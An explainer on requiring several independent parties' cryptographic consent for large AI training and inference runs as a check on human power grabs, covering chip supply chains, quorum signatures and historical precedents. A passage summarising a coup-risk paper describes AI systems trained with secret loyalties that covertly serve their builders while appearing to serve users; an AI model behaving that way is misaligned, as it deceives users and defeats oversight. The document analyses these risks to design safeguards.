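# Requiring many people's consent for large-scale AI computing, as a safeguard against power grabs

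## Why control of computing matters for a power grab

Multi-party control of AI computing is a proposed safeguard against misuse of advanced artificial intelligence by the people who command it. A very large AI job would need the consent of several independent parties to start or to continue. Supporters want to prevent power grabs, in which one person or a small group tries to take or keep political control illegitimately. They worry that AI systems could soon do the work that such attempts have always needed many people to do.

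Supporters of this safeguard focus on computing because the most capable AI systems need so much of it, and because the hardware is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons now usually cited. An outsider can find AI chips, count them and deny a user access to them, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is public. Only a few firms know how to make the chips.

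### Compute, runs and clusters

"Compute" means the processing power of AI chips, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Training is the computation that produces or changes a model. The chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Inference means running a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program.

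Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), took about 5 × 10^26 operations. This was the largest training run of known size that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, had listed by mid-2026. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. At full speed, one H100 would need some 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

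That waiting is why the computers in a cluster have to be closely connected. Sastry and his co-authors use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. In training, each chip handles a share of the job and constantly exchanges results with the others, so the network between them has to be very fast, and developers usually keep the whole cluster in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Operators can divide a site of that size among many jobs and users, so it doesn't necessarily serve a single run.

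Inference can be done in smaller pieces than training. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a developer needs a large fleet of chips to run enough copies to serve a billion users or operate a million AI workers. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Over that year, the company split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. With one million H100s, a developer could carry out dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

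Approval rules would cover only large training or inference runs, meaning those that use more than a set amount of compute, called the compute threshold.

### The organisations behind a run

A large run depends on a chain of organisations, and they differ a great deal in how soon they could stop it.

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML can refuse to sell new machines, which would limit chip production years later, and it can stop servicing the machines it has sold. Neither step would stop a run that is already under way. Upgrades and maintenance brought in 8.2 billion euros in 2025, a quarter of ASML's revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Without that service, a chip factory would presumably lose output gradually, and AI developers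 would notice even later.

The next stage is chip manufacturing, where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. If TSMC stopped, the supply of new chips would shrink quickly, but clusters already running would carry on. Sastry and colleagues found that even in ordinary times, companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports a further lag of weeks or months between the delivery of chips and their use in a working cluster. A refusal at this stage would therefore affect runs planned for the following year.

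Much the same holds for the chip designer. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, though Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also supply AI chips. A designer can refuse to sell a chip, but once sold, the chip runs without further permission, which some approval schemes would change.

The data-centre operator, which runs the building, power, cooling and hardware, can act within minutes rather than months. Users reach the chips only through network links that the operator sets up. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip has the crude option of disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Stopping a training run doesn't destroy it, however, because developers save copies of a half-trained model as they go and can resume on another cluster if they have one.

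The cloud provider rents computing to others and controls their access to it. It is often the same company as the operator, but it can cut off one customer without interrupting the others in the building, and can do so as fast as the operator can pull a cable. It may not have the right to, however, and a deal between SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic illustrates this difference between ability and right.

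In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

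The terms that Anthropic has since disclosed make leaving the agreement slower. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October 2026 filing, under which either side can give 90 days' notice, but only after fixed periods end in January and March 2027. The earliest exit under the contract is therefore in April 2027. However, SpaceX could physically cut Anthropic off immediately and argue about damages later. SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator in June that other customers would readily take the capacity, so the company might not lose much by doing this.

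The last party is the AI developer, whose engineers launch and monitor the run and can end it with a command. They can act fastest and are the best informed, but they answer to the people the safeguard is meant to restrain.

The number of separate organisations that can stop an AI run within minutes depends on the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so an outside firm can halt most of their runs immediately. Google designs its own chips, owns data centres, sells cloud access and owns the developer Google DeepMind. When DeepMind trains a model on Google's machines, only Google can stop the run within minutes. SpaceX is in a similar position when it trains Grok on its own hardware.

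Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Use is less concentrated than ownership. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026).

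### The argument that AI could replace a ruler's followers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could become more than a product and be used to seize political power. If so, control of the computing that AI runs on matters politically. The paper was published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

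The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. An army needs soldiers, a government needs officials to carry out its orders, and an economy needs workers. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, talk to a journalist or go on strike. On this account, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A plotter needs help from many people, and most of them will refuse.

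If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, someone plotting to seize power no longer has to persuade anyone to help. Davidson and his co-authors consider systems far more capable than those of early 2025, which would be better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and able to control robots. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain. The whole army would not have to consist of machines. Davidson and his co-authors count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

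They name three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could staff an army, a government or a company with AI systems that openly obey one person.
- **Secret loyalty.** The builders of an AI system could train it to serve them covertly while it appears to serve its users, and to pass that allegiance on to the systems it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking than anything their opponents have.

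Exclusive access is the factor most closely tied to compute. Training costs could rise until only a few projects can afford them. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project could get far ahead of its rivals, or a government could merge the rivals into one project for security. Managers inside that project could restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities but exempt themselves. Researchers who need access today would lose it when AI takes over their jobs. Senior figures could also direct compute to their own projects.

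That path ends with a handful of people commanding an enormous AI workforce, made up of copies of a model running inference on chips in someone's data centre. A plotter with a stolen model and a few dozen chips would have a clever adviser, but would need a large fleet of chips to run an army of analysts, hackers and engineers. This is the main reason to think that control over compute could be a check on power, though it doesn't establish how large a fleet a coup would take.

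The argument has weak points, some of which its proponents concede. They do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect pressure for systems that obey the law, above all in the army and the civil service. If that pressure succeeded, a government staffed by AI might refuse unlawful orders more often than one staffed by frightened people. They reply that the law is often unclear in the very crises that matter, that heads of state have real authority to press for obedience, and that a war or an emergency cuts scrutiny short. That seems right, but the argument rests on scenarios and the history of human coups, and there has been no AI-enabled coup to test it against.

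Two of the risk factors, singular and secret loyalties, become most dangerous after governments and armies have started using AI on a large scale, which gives everyone else some warning. Exclusive access can become dangerous without that step because it can grow inside a single company or agency. The paper recommends audits, rules for what AI systems may do, and dividing authority over AI among several bodies.

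### Labour and consent

A large computing run can depend on people for their labour or for their consent. Technicians who replace failed parts in a data centre supply labour. They have some power over the cluster, because it would gradually break down if they all walked out. But nobody asks them whether a run should go ahead, and those who work for a cloud provider may not know what the customer is computing.

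By contrast, an official whose signature the run requires supplies only consent. The machines would work the same without the official, so only a rule, or a lock that enforces the rule, makes the signature necessary.

Workers' power to stop work and the power to withhold consent can each disappear without the other. Robots that repaired servers would end the need for technicians without changing a rule that requires approval, and a decree could abolish that rule while technicians were still needed. No law is needed to create workers' power, but it works slowly, and only if enough people stop at the same time and nobody can replace them. The power to withhold consent can be used quickly and held by a few people, but somebody has to set it up beforehand and defend it against the leaders it binds.

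In the history that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the soldiers who had to carry out an order could also refuse it. If AI takes over their work, that chance to refuse disappears unless someone has built it in elsewhere. Multi-party control is an attempt to build it in at the data centre. Present arrangements are far from this. As Anthropic's landlord, SpaceX has a hold over the company and its consent matters, but SpaceX is only one party and has a competing AI business.

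People who take the danger seriously differ on the remedy. Some would require several independent parties to approve any large run. Others would rely on having many separate owners and suppliers, so that nobody controls enough compute to dominate the rest. A third group wants no approval requirement. They disagree about four questions: whether a power grab needs runs large enough to fall under such a rule, whether anyone can enforce it, whether the approvers would refuse a run that would help someone seize power, and whether data centres will still need people.

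## The case for requiring several approvals before a large run

People who would require approval for every large run argue that ordinary law is a weak deterrent to power grabs. Courts and prosecutors deter abuses because they can punish the offender afterwards. Someone who has taken over a country controls the courts, so a plotter who expects to win has little reason to fear them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that AI chips that enforce rules by themselves would be most valuable if breaking a rule could do irreversible damage or leave nobody able to punish the offender. A successful power grab might do both, so supporters want a check that works before the run begins.

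Approval rules also make it easier to resist a power grab. Soldiers or technicians who refuse to help a plotter usually need many others to join them, but a doubtful or frightened approver can withhold consent by doing nothing, without first finding allies. The case for these rules requires only that several signatures be harder to get than one, so it doesn't depend on approvers being unusually brave.

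Requiring several approvals could be a modest burden if the rule covered only the very largest training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and each does so once or twice a year. The runs take months and need a lot of planning beforehand, so a week or two of review would add little delay. Belfield compares advance approval by a regulator with the permission that governments already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The comparison is weaker for inference, which runs continuously and serves many purposes.

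### Four proposals and their purposes

The best-known version of the idea appears in a few paragraphs of a 2024 paper on computing power by Sastry and colleagues. They suggested splitting control of the "start switch" for large amounts of compute among several parties, or giving it to a third party. Whoever held control would cast digital votes and vetoes on the riskiest training runs and inference jobs. Manufacturers would modify the chips to process a workload only if every party had signed it cryptographically. Within one country, the signatories might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

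Sastry and his co-authors called requiring several approvals speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Their main purpose was to stop dangerous training runs. They thought it might also help distribute power, by making it harder for a lone actor to take a step with huge effects on everyone else, but they worried about the power each veto holder would have.

Belfield, one of their co-authors, included the mechanism in a proposed treaty on AI chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chips for a frontier training run would start working only after all parties approved the workload, which Belfield describes as "akin to distributing a veto". The requirement is meant to discourage smuggling, because a smuggled chip would be useless to a buyer who couldn't get the approvals.

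Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a small security processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything that went in or out. It could require an operating licence, a time-limited cryptographic permission, before the chip did certain kinds of work. The designers could require signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that several states might have to approve any large new training run if milder measures failed to reassure rivals. They fear that one state could use AI to gain an overwhelming lead, and that others might attack to prevent it.

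In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One tool Aguirre describes is metered permission, in which a "governor" licenses a limited amount of training or inference and the user must then ask for more. Aguirre adds in a footnote that the chips could require signed messages from N of M governors, so that several parties shared control. Aguirre lists concentration of power among the dangers of advanced AI, but mainly means a few giant companies that absorb much of the economy and might take over governments or be taken over by them.

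None of the four proposals was written mainly to stop a leader from seizing power at home. The case for using multi-party control for that purpose combines mechanisms from arms control and AI safety with Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument about coups.

To protect against a domestic power grab, the approvers must include people in the country whom its leader can't command. Suppose a large run needed approval from the governments of the United States, China and the European Union. This would stop any one of them from racing ahead of the others, but an American president plotting against American institutions would presumably control the American approval. The other two governments might refuse, or they might approve the run in return for a concession on trade.

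### How the signatures work

A quorum is a rule that at least k of n approvers must consent. Its cryptographic form uses digital signatures. Each approver has a secret private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The approver signs a file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that file.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^27 operations, about twice as many as Grok 4 needed, under a 4-of-5 rule. The procedure could run as follows.

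1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the five public keys and the number four in each chip's security processor.
2. The developer writes a request that identifies the code, the chips, the maximum number of operations and the dates. Software turns this file into a hash, a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. Any change to the file produces a different hash.
3. Each approver reads the request and decides. Those who consent sign the hash with their private keys, which can stay in five different buildings or countries.
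4. The developer collects the signatures and sends them to the chips with the request. Each security processor works out the hash for itself and goes through the signatures. It ignores anyone who isn't on the list or whom it has already counted, and checks the rest against the stored public keys.
5. If the processor finds four valid signatures, it accepts the request as a licence and lets the chip work. If it finds fewer, the chip stays blocked.
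6. A secure clock tracks the licence. When it expires, the chip slows down or stops unless the developer has supplied a new one.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for the check in steps four and five. The pseudocode is for updates to the rules a chip enforces, but the same logic would work for a training run. Ignoring repeated signatures prevents one approver from signing four times, and the hash prevents the developer from getting approval for one request and submitting another.

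The signatures prove only that four approvers accepted a description of the run. The chip would also have to check that its work matched that description, which is much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of multi-party control over training runs and rated the technology speculative.

A threshold signature can do the same job with a single signing key. *FedPoP* (2025), a paper on proving who took part in a joint training project, describes how designers split the key into n shares so that any k holders can together produce one signature. The chip then needs to store only one public key. The signature also hides which members of the group signed. That could protect anyone who refused to approve a run from reprisals, at least if whoever collected the partial signatures kept quiet. But it would also hide who had approved a run that later helped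 someone seize power. Separate signatures seem better for officials who ought to answer for their decisions.

### Choosing the quorum

Requiring everyone's consent gives the strongest protection against a bad run, but it also lets any one approver stop a good one. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) gives the example of a company whose employees must jointly approve a large purchase. If any of several different subsets of the employees can approve it, no single person can block the purchase.

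The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose that there are five approvers who decide independently. Each has a 30 per cent chance of consenting to an illegitimate run and a 95 per cent chance of consenting to a legitimate one. If p is the chance that one approver consents, the chance that at least four of the five do so is

5p^4(1 − p) + p^5.

The result is about 0.031 for an illegitimate run (p = 0.3) and about 0.977 for a legitimate one (p = 0.95). The same method gives the other rows of the table.

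| Rule | Illegitimate runs that pass | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| One approver | 30% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 23% |

With these numbers, a 4-of-5 rule stops more illegitimate runs than a single approver and blocks fewer legitimate ones. Requiring unanimity stops most of the remaining illegitimate runs, but it blocks ten times as many legitimate ones as the 4-of-5 rule, because any one of the five people can block a run.

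The percentages are invented, and assuming that the approvers decide independently favours the rule. If the plotter already controls one of the five, only three of the other four need to consent, and the chance of passing a 4-of-5 rule rises from 3 to 8 per cent. If the plotter controls two, it rises to 22 per cent. In the worst case, one threat or one wave of patriotic feeling sways all five the same way, and the chance is 30 per cent under any of these rules, so the additional approvers provide no extra protection.

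Supporters insist that the approvers have different employers and be appointed by different people, because five officials who all owe their jobs to one minister might offer little more protection than one official.

### Who approves, and who can change the list

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the choice of approvers at greatest length, though for a treaty between states. In its basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules on the chips. A larger and more varied group would make abuse harder but would take longer to agree.

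Applying this design to individual runs would reverse the effect of unanimity. When every state must agree to a new restriction, the state least worried about risk decides how strict the rules become, so unanimity protects the freedom to compute. Requiring every state to agree to a run would limit that freedom, because the most cautious state would decide whether the run goes ahead.

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving states different numbers of votes. If a decision needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only by holding more than n − k, since otherwise the other states have enough votes to pass it. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because the rest might combine against them. But they acknowledge that being able to overrule a single state could help counter a concentration of power. The equivalent for a national approval rule would be a quorum that the government's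 own appointees could neither reach nor block alone.

The list of approvers needs protection too. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update to the chip's software can change who may sign and how many signatures are needed. A plotter who got one such update accepted could replace the approvers instead of persuading them. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for more important updates. It would make sense to require the most signatures for changes to the list itself, along with the consent of the existing approvers.

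### What approvers need to know

An approver who knows nothing about a run can only trust the developer or refuse. Sastry and colleagues noted that approvers would need to know a run's relevant features, some of which might be trade secrets or private data. They suggested more research on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might be able to prove that a run stayed below a certain size without handing over its code.

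Technical facts like these are more useful in a safety review than in a search for a power grab. Petrie and colleagues concede that their hardware couldn't establish who really benefits from a workload, which is close to the central question for someone trying to prevent a coup. Training a model with a secret loyalty might take the same chips and number of operations as training one without it, with only slightly different data.

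Approvers would need evidence from people as well as from chips. They would want to know who could use the finished model, whose orders it would follow and which managers were exempt from its restrictions. Auditors inside the project and employees with a protected way to report concerns could supply some of this evidence. Approvers probably could not answer these questions from a form that the developer had filled in.

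Approving inference runs is even harder, because a fleet of chips can change tasks within minutes. The same model might answer customers' questions in the morning and plan a purge of the civil service in the afternoon, and the chips' workload would show little difference. Consent would therefore have to cover the system's purposes and users, and someone would have to keep checking them.

### When an approver is silent

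An approver who is ill or has lost the key has the same effect as one who refuses. In the earlier example, if one approver is absent under a 4-of-5 rule, all four others must consent, and the share of legitimate runs blocked rises from 2 to 19 per cent. A 5-of-5 rule would block every run until the missing approver returned. Ansari lists how to treat an unresponsive signatory among the questions the proposals have left open.

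Treating silence as consent would prevent delays but remove much of the protection against power grabs. A plotter could arrest an approver or cut their telephone line, then wait for the deadline to pass. Letting deputies stand in for absent approvers would be safer, provided that the leader didn't choose the deputies and that the chips counted approvals from an approver and their deputy as one.

Under the treaty Aarne and Petrie propose, all the approvers would have to sign a new set of rules, but a majority could extend the existing set if they failed to agree. That would stop one state from disabling everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But if an extension needed too few signatures, a state could help approve stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and use them in a hidden data centre. Similarly, if approvals for individual runs were easy to extend, a developer could get full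 approval for something harmless, then need only a few friendly signatures to keep the chips running for another purpose.

Chip owners reasonably fear that approvers might shut down ordinary computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline of permitted work that no authority could withdraw, such as anything on a small enough cluster. They also describe licences that need a signature from only one of several governments, so a chip would stop only if all of them withheld consent. A designer could require one signature for everyday use and four for a very large run.

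### One approval or many

A single approval at the start leaves the developer free to do as it likes afterwards. It also makes the approvers decide when they know least, before there is a model to test. Renewable licences would let them reconsider as the work went on.

Approvers can also stop a run by declining to renew the licence. The owner of a chip controls the messages that reach it and could block an order to shut down, but can't forge the approvers' signatures needed for renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off switch.

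The length of the licence determines how long a plotter could carry on after losing the approvers' consent. Petrie and Aarne mention three months as a possible term. That might be acceptable for routine safety rules, but many coups have been over in days. Aguirre's metered permissions could be small enough that a model would need almost continuous relicensing. But approvers couldn't realistically review a file every hour, so very frequent renewals would probably have to be automatic, with people stepping in only to stop them.

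Petrie and Aarne note that a licence could be limited by a secure clock or by a count of the cycles the chip has run. With a cycle counter, an operator could leave chips idle and save up permitted use for later. Someone planning a power grab would have good reason to build such a reserve, which favours the clock.

Frequent renewal makes it more likely that legitimate runs will be interrupted. Suppose the five approvers decide afresh every month on a legitimate six-month run, each with the same 95 per cent chance of consenting each time. A 4-of-5 rule would interrupt about 13 per cent of such runs, and a 5-of-5 rule about 79 per cent. Real approvers would be more consistent, since someone who agreed in March will usually agree in April, but combining unanimity with monthly renewal still looks like a poor choice.

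### Locks on nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for dividing control over a dangerous technology. A weapon with such a lock can't be armed until someone enters the right code, and later versions lock up after a few wrong attempts. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, some of which were held by small American detachments on allied bases.

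The lock checks the code but can't detect how many people agreed to enter it. A separate practice, the two-person rule, forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. America's Minuteman missile crews work on the same principle. Two officers must act together to send a launch command, and a launch normally needs a second crew in another control centre to do the same.

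The requirement for knowledge also applies to AI, because an approver who couldn't recognise a suspicious training run would provide little check on it.

A lock also depends on the people who set its codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command had kept the missiles' unlocking codes at all zeros until 1977 because it worried the locks might delay a wartime launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the organisation the locks were meant to restrain had made them useless without telling the civilians who ordered them.

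The more serious limit is that two-person rules bind the US president's subordinates but not the president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The president may consult advisers and then uses a code to prove his or her identity to military officers, who check that the order is authentic and pass it on. Officers may refuse an order that is plainly illegal, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

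An approval rule for AI could easily have the same gap. If a company or government chose all the approvers from its own staff, an engineer might need four signatures to start a run, but the chief executive or president could order the four to sign. Supporters can answer that training is less urgent than a nuclear launch. The usual reason for leaving the president's authority over nuclear weapons undivided is speed, since incoming missiles could arrive within half an hour, but a training run that takes months can wait for a second opinion. A leader might claim the same urgency for inference in a war or an emergency, and that claim would be harder to dismiss.

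### The key to the internet's directory

The internet's domain name system provides a civilian precedent with a real quorum. It turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010 its operators have signed its top level, the root zone, to help computers detect forged answers. Trust in all the signatures below the root zone depends on one master key, held by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system. ICANN keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites in California and Virginia.

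Each site has seven outside volunteers from the internet community, all from different countries. The device works only with the smartcards of at least three of them. About four times a year, volunteers and ICANN staff hold a ceremony that follows a published script and that anyone can watch online. They use the master key to sign the working keys for the coming months. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, then uses the working keys to sign the directory. These signatures expire, so the group has to meet again.

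This shows that people from different organisations can operate a quorum with expiring permissions for years, on a system that much of the world relies on. But the volunteers have an easier task than AI approvers would, because they only check that everyone follows the procedure and don't have to decide whether the internet should keep running for another three months. They are also under heavy pressure to sign, because many computers would start to reject the directory's answers if the signatures ran out. The ceremonies therefore provide little evidence about whether approvers would refuse someone powerful.

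They do show what can happen to shared control in an emergency. In February 2020 a safe at the California site wouldn't open, and the ceremony was delayed several days while a locksmith drilled into it. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Several of them sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN, whose staff used the smartcards inside while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, and the next ceremony didn't take place until February 2021. The volunteers had agreed to this, and it kept the system running, but during the ceremony ICANN's staff physically held everything they needed to use the master key.

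## The case for many separate owners and suppliers

Some people would rather rely on separate ownership than on a formal approval rule, which gives a plotter a list of people to threaten or replace. If different organisations make the chips, run the data centres and develop the models, anyone who wants to seize power with AI needs all of them to keep cooperating. Each has its own shareholders, customers and lawyers, and can refuse without holding a cryptographic key. Separate ownership also adds no paperwork to ordinary computing runs.

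*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an imaginary industry in which one company makes the chips, another writes the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains models and a fifth adapts them to particular tasks. Any of the five could slow the others down by refusing to work with them, though probably none could halt AI development. If one company did all five jobs, everything would depend on its caution. Combining successive stages of production in one firm is called vertical integration, and splitting them up is called vertical disintegration. AI Impacts wanted to slow down dangerous AI rather than prevent coups, but a supplier's refusal would work the same way against a coup.

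### How many suppliers at each stage

A refusal has little force if the buyer can go to a competitor. Suppose a project must pass through five stages, each with n interchangeable firms. As with the approvers earlier, each firm decides independently, with a 30 per cent chance of serving an illegitimate project and a 95 per cent chance of serving a legitimate one. The project gets through a stage unless all n firms refuse. If p is the chance that one firm agrees, the chance of getting through all five stages is

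[1 − (1 − p)^n]^5.

| Firms at each stage | Illegitimate projects that pass | Legitimate projects blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 2 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 87% | almost none |

Having one firm at each stage has the same effect as requiring all five approvers to agree. Having two works about as well as requiring four of the five to agree. With ten firms at each stage, there is a willing supplier for nearly every project.

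These numbers probably overstate how likely firms are to refuse illegitimate projects. An approver has to read a request and decide, whereas a supplier makes money by selling and may never learn what the customer is doing. If each firm had a 90 per cent chance of serving an illegitimate project, 59 per cent of such projects would pass even with a single firm at every stage.

AI Impacts therefore thinks it would be better for competing AI companies to merge or cooperate. But this could make a power grab easier, because a sole developer would have exclusive access to the best AI. Competing developers can examine one another's systems, and anyone plotting a power grab inside one company would face other companies with comparable technology. Someone who wanted both kinds of protection would prefer few chip makers and several developers, which is roughly how the industry is arranged now.

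### The advice of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar

In their Forethought paper on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend spreading decisions about AI among companies, governments and countries. They favour vertical disintegration, which means splitting the stages of the AI supply chain among separate firms. For example, policymakers could encourage firms that specialise in adapting models or selling access to them, and discourage AI developers from designing their own chips.

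They find contracts between AI companies and governments particularly promising, because such contracts are fairly easy to introduce and would address much of the danger. Each side could veto especially dangerous projects or uses. For example, a defence ministry might need the developer's agreement before letting a model command drones, and the developer might need the ministry's agreement before training a model to design weapons. A president or chief executive plotting a coup would then need the other side's help.

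The company's veto is stronger if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can then cut the ministry off. If the ministry has a copy on its own machines, the company may be able to do little except sue. Davidson and his co-authors count technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. But mutual vetoes don't help if the president and the chief executive plot together, or if the company gives in to pressure.

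One proposal is for militaries to buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that no one supplier's systems would be enough for a coup. These suppliers would also use AI from different developers in their design work, because otherwise a single developer's secretly loyal model could corrupt all their products.

They advise against merging AI development into one central project unless other risks make it necessary. Outsiders would struggle to check such a project's models for secret loyalties, and the project's own AI auditors might share those loyalties. No comparable systems would exist to monitor it, and the government and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. They concede that a central project might have less reason to race, could invest more in safety and could protect its models better from theft. If a government created one anyway, they would want it to keep private partners,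 license several companies to sell access to its models, and accept oversight from legislators, courts and ideally allies.

Belfield proposes roughly this kind of project, a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments that would carry out the largest training runs at very secure sites. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or a single state. It would have fewer owners than today's industry but involve more governments.

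Davidson and his co-authors suggest that regulators could require approval for some dangerous work, and that projects using a lot of compute could need more people to sign them off. They don't treat separate ownership as a substitute for this approval.

### The Quebec Agreement

They cite the *Quebec Agreement*, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb, as a model for sharing decisions between countries. President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill secretly signed it in August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other. Neither would use it against anyone else, or give anyone else information about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials, but its members remained under their governments'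 control.

Both consent clauses mattered during the war. In 1944 the United States and Canada objected to a British deal to share nuclear information with France, and Britain broke its promise to the French. In July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. The United States, which had the factories, had enforced its veto, while Britain, which had given up its own wartime programme, agreed when asked. These two decisions between allies are little evidence of how a reluctant partner would behave.

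A new arrangement ended Britain's veto in January 1948. Congress had learned of the veto only in May 1947, and Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had pressed the government to get rid of it. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records that President Harry Truman offered Prime Minister Clement Attlee a spoken assurance instead in December 1950. Truman said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but he refused to put this in writing, saying that writing down a man's word made it no better. American officials later held that Truman had corrected his statement about consulting Britain, and they got the British to delete it from the copy of the minutes the British handed over.

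Britain also had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* explains that the two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946. Britain accumulated far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. When talks reopened in November 1947, one of the American aims was to get the British stockpile. Under the new arrangement, the United States got most of the available ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, fewer than it wanted.

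The ore seems to have given Britain more bargaining power than the signed promise did, which supports the case for separate suppliers. But Britain still gave up the veto and most of its stockpile in the talks. The original agreement also didn't limit what either leader could do at home, so it is a better precedent for restraining states than for stopping a domestic coup.

### Who could refuse to supply

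Several companies in the AI supply chain supply something as scarce as the uranium was. Belfield reports that each type of nuclear-related dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

The figures below for chip making and design come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

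| Stage | Dominant suppliers | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML makes all extreme ultraviolet machines | New machines, spare parts, engineers, software |
| Advanced chip making | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | New chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it; SK Hynix had over half the market in 2025 | Memory for new chips |
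| AI chip design | Nvidia accounts for over 60% of AI computing power; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest | New chips, replacements, firmware updates |

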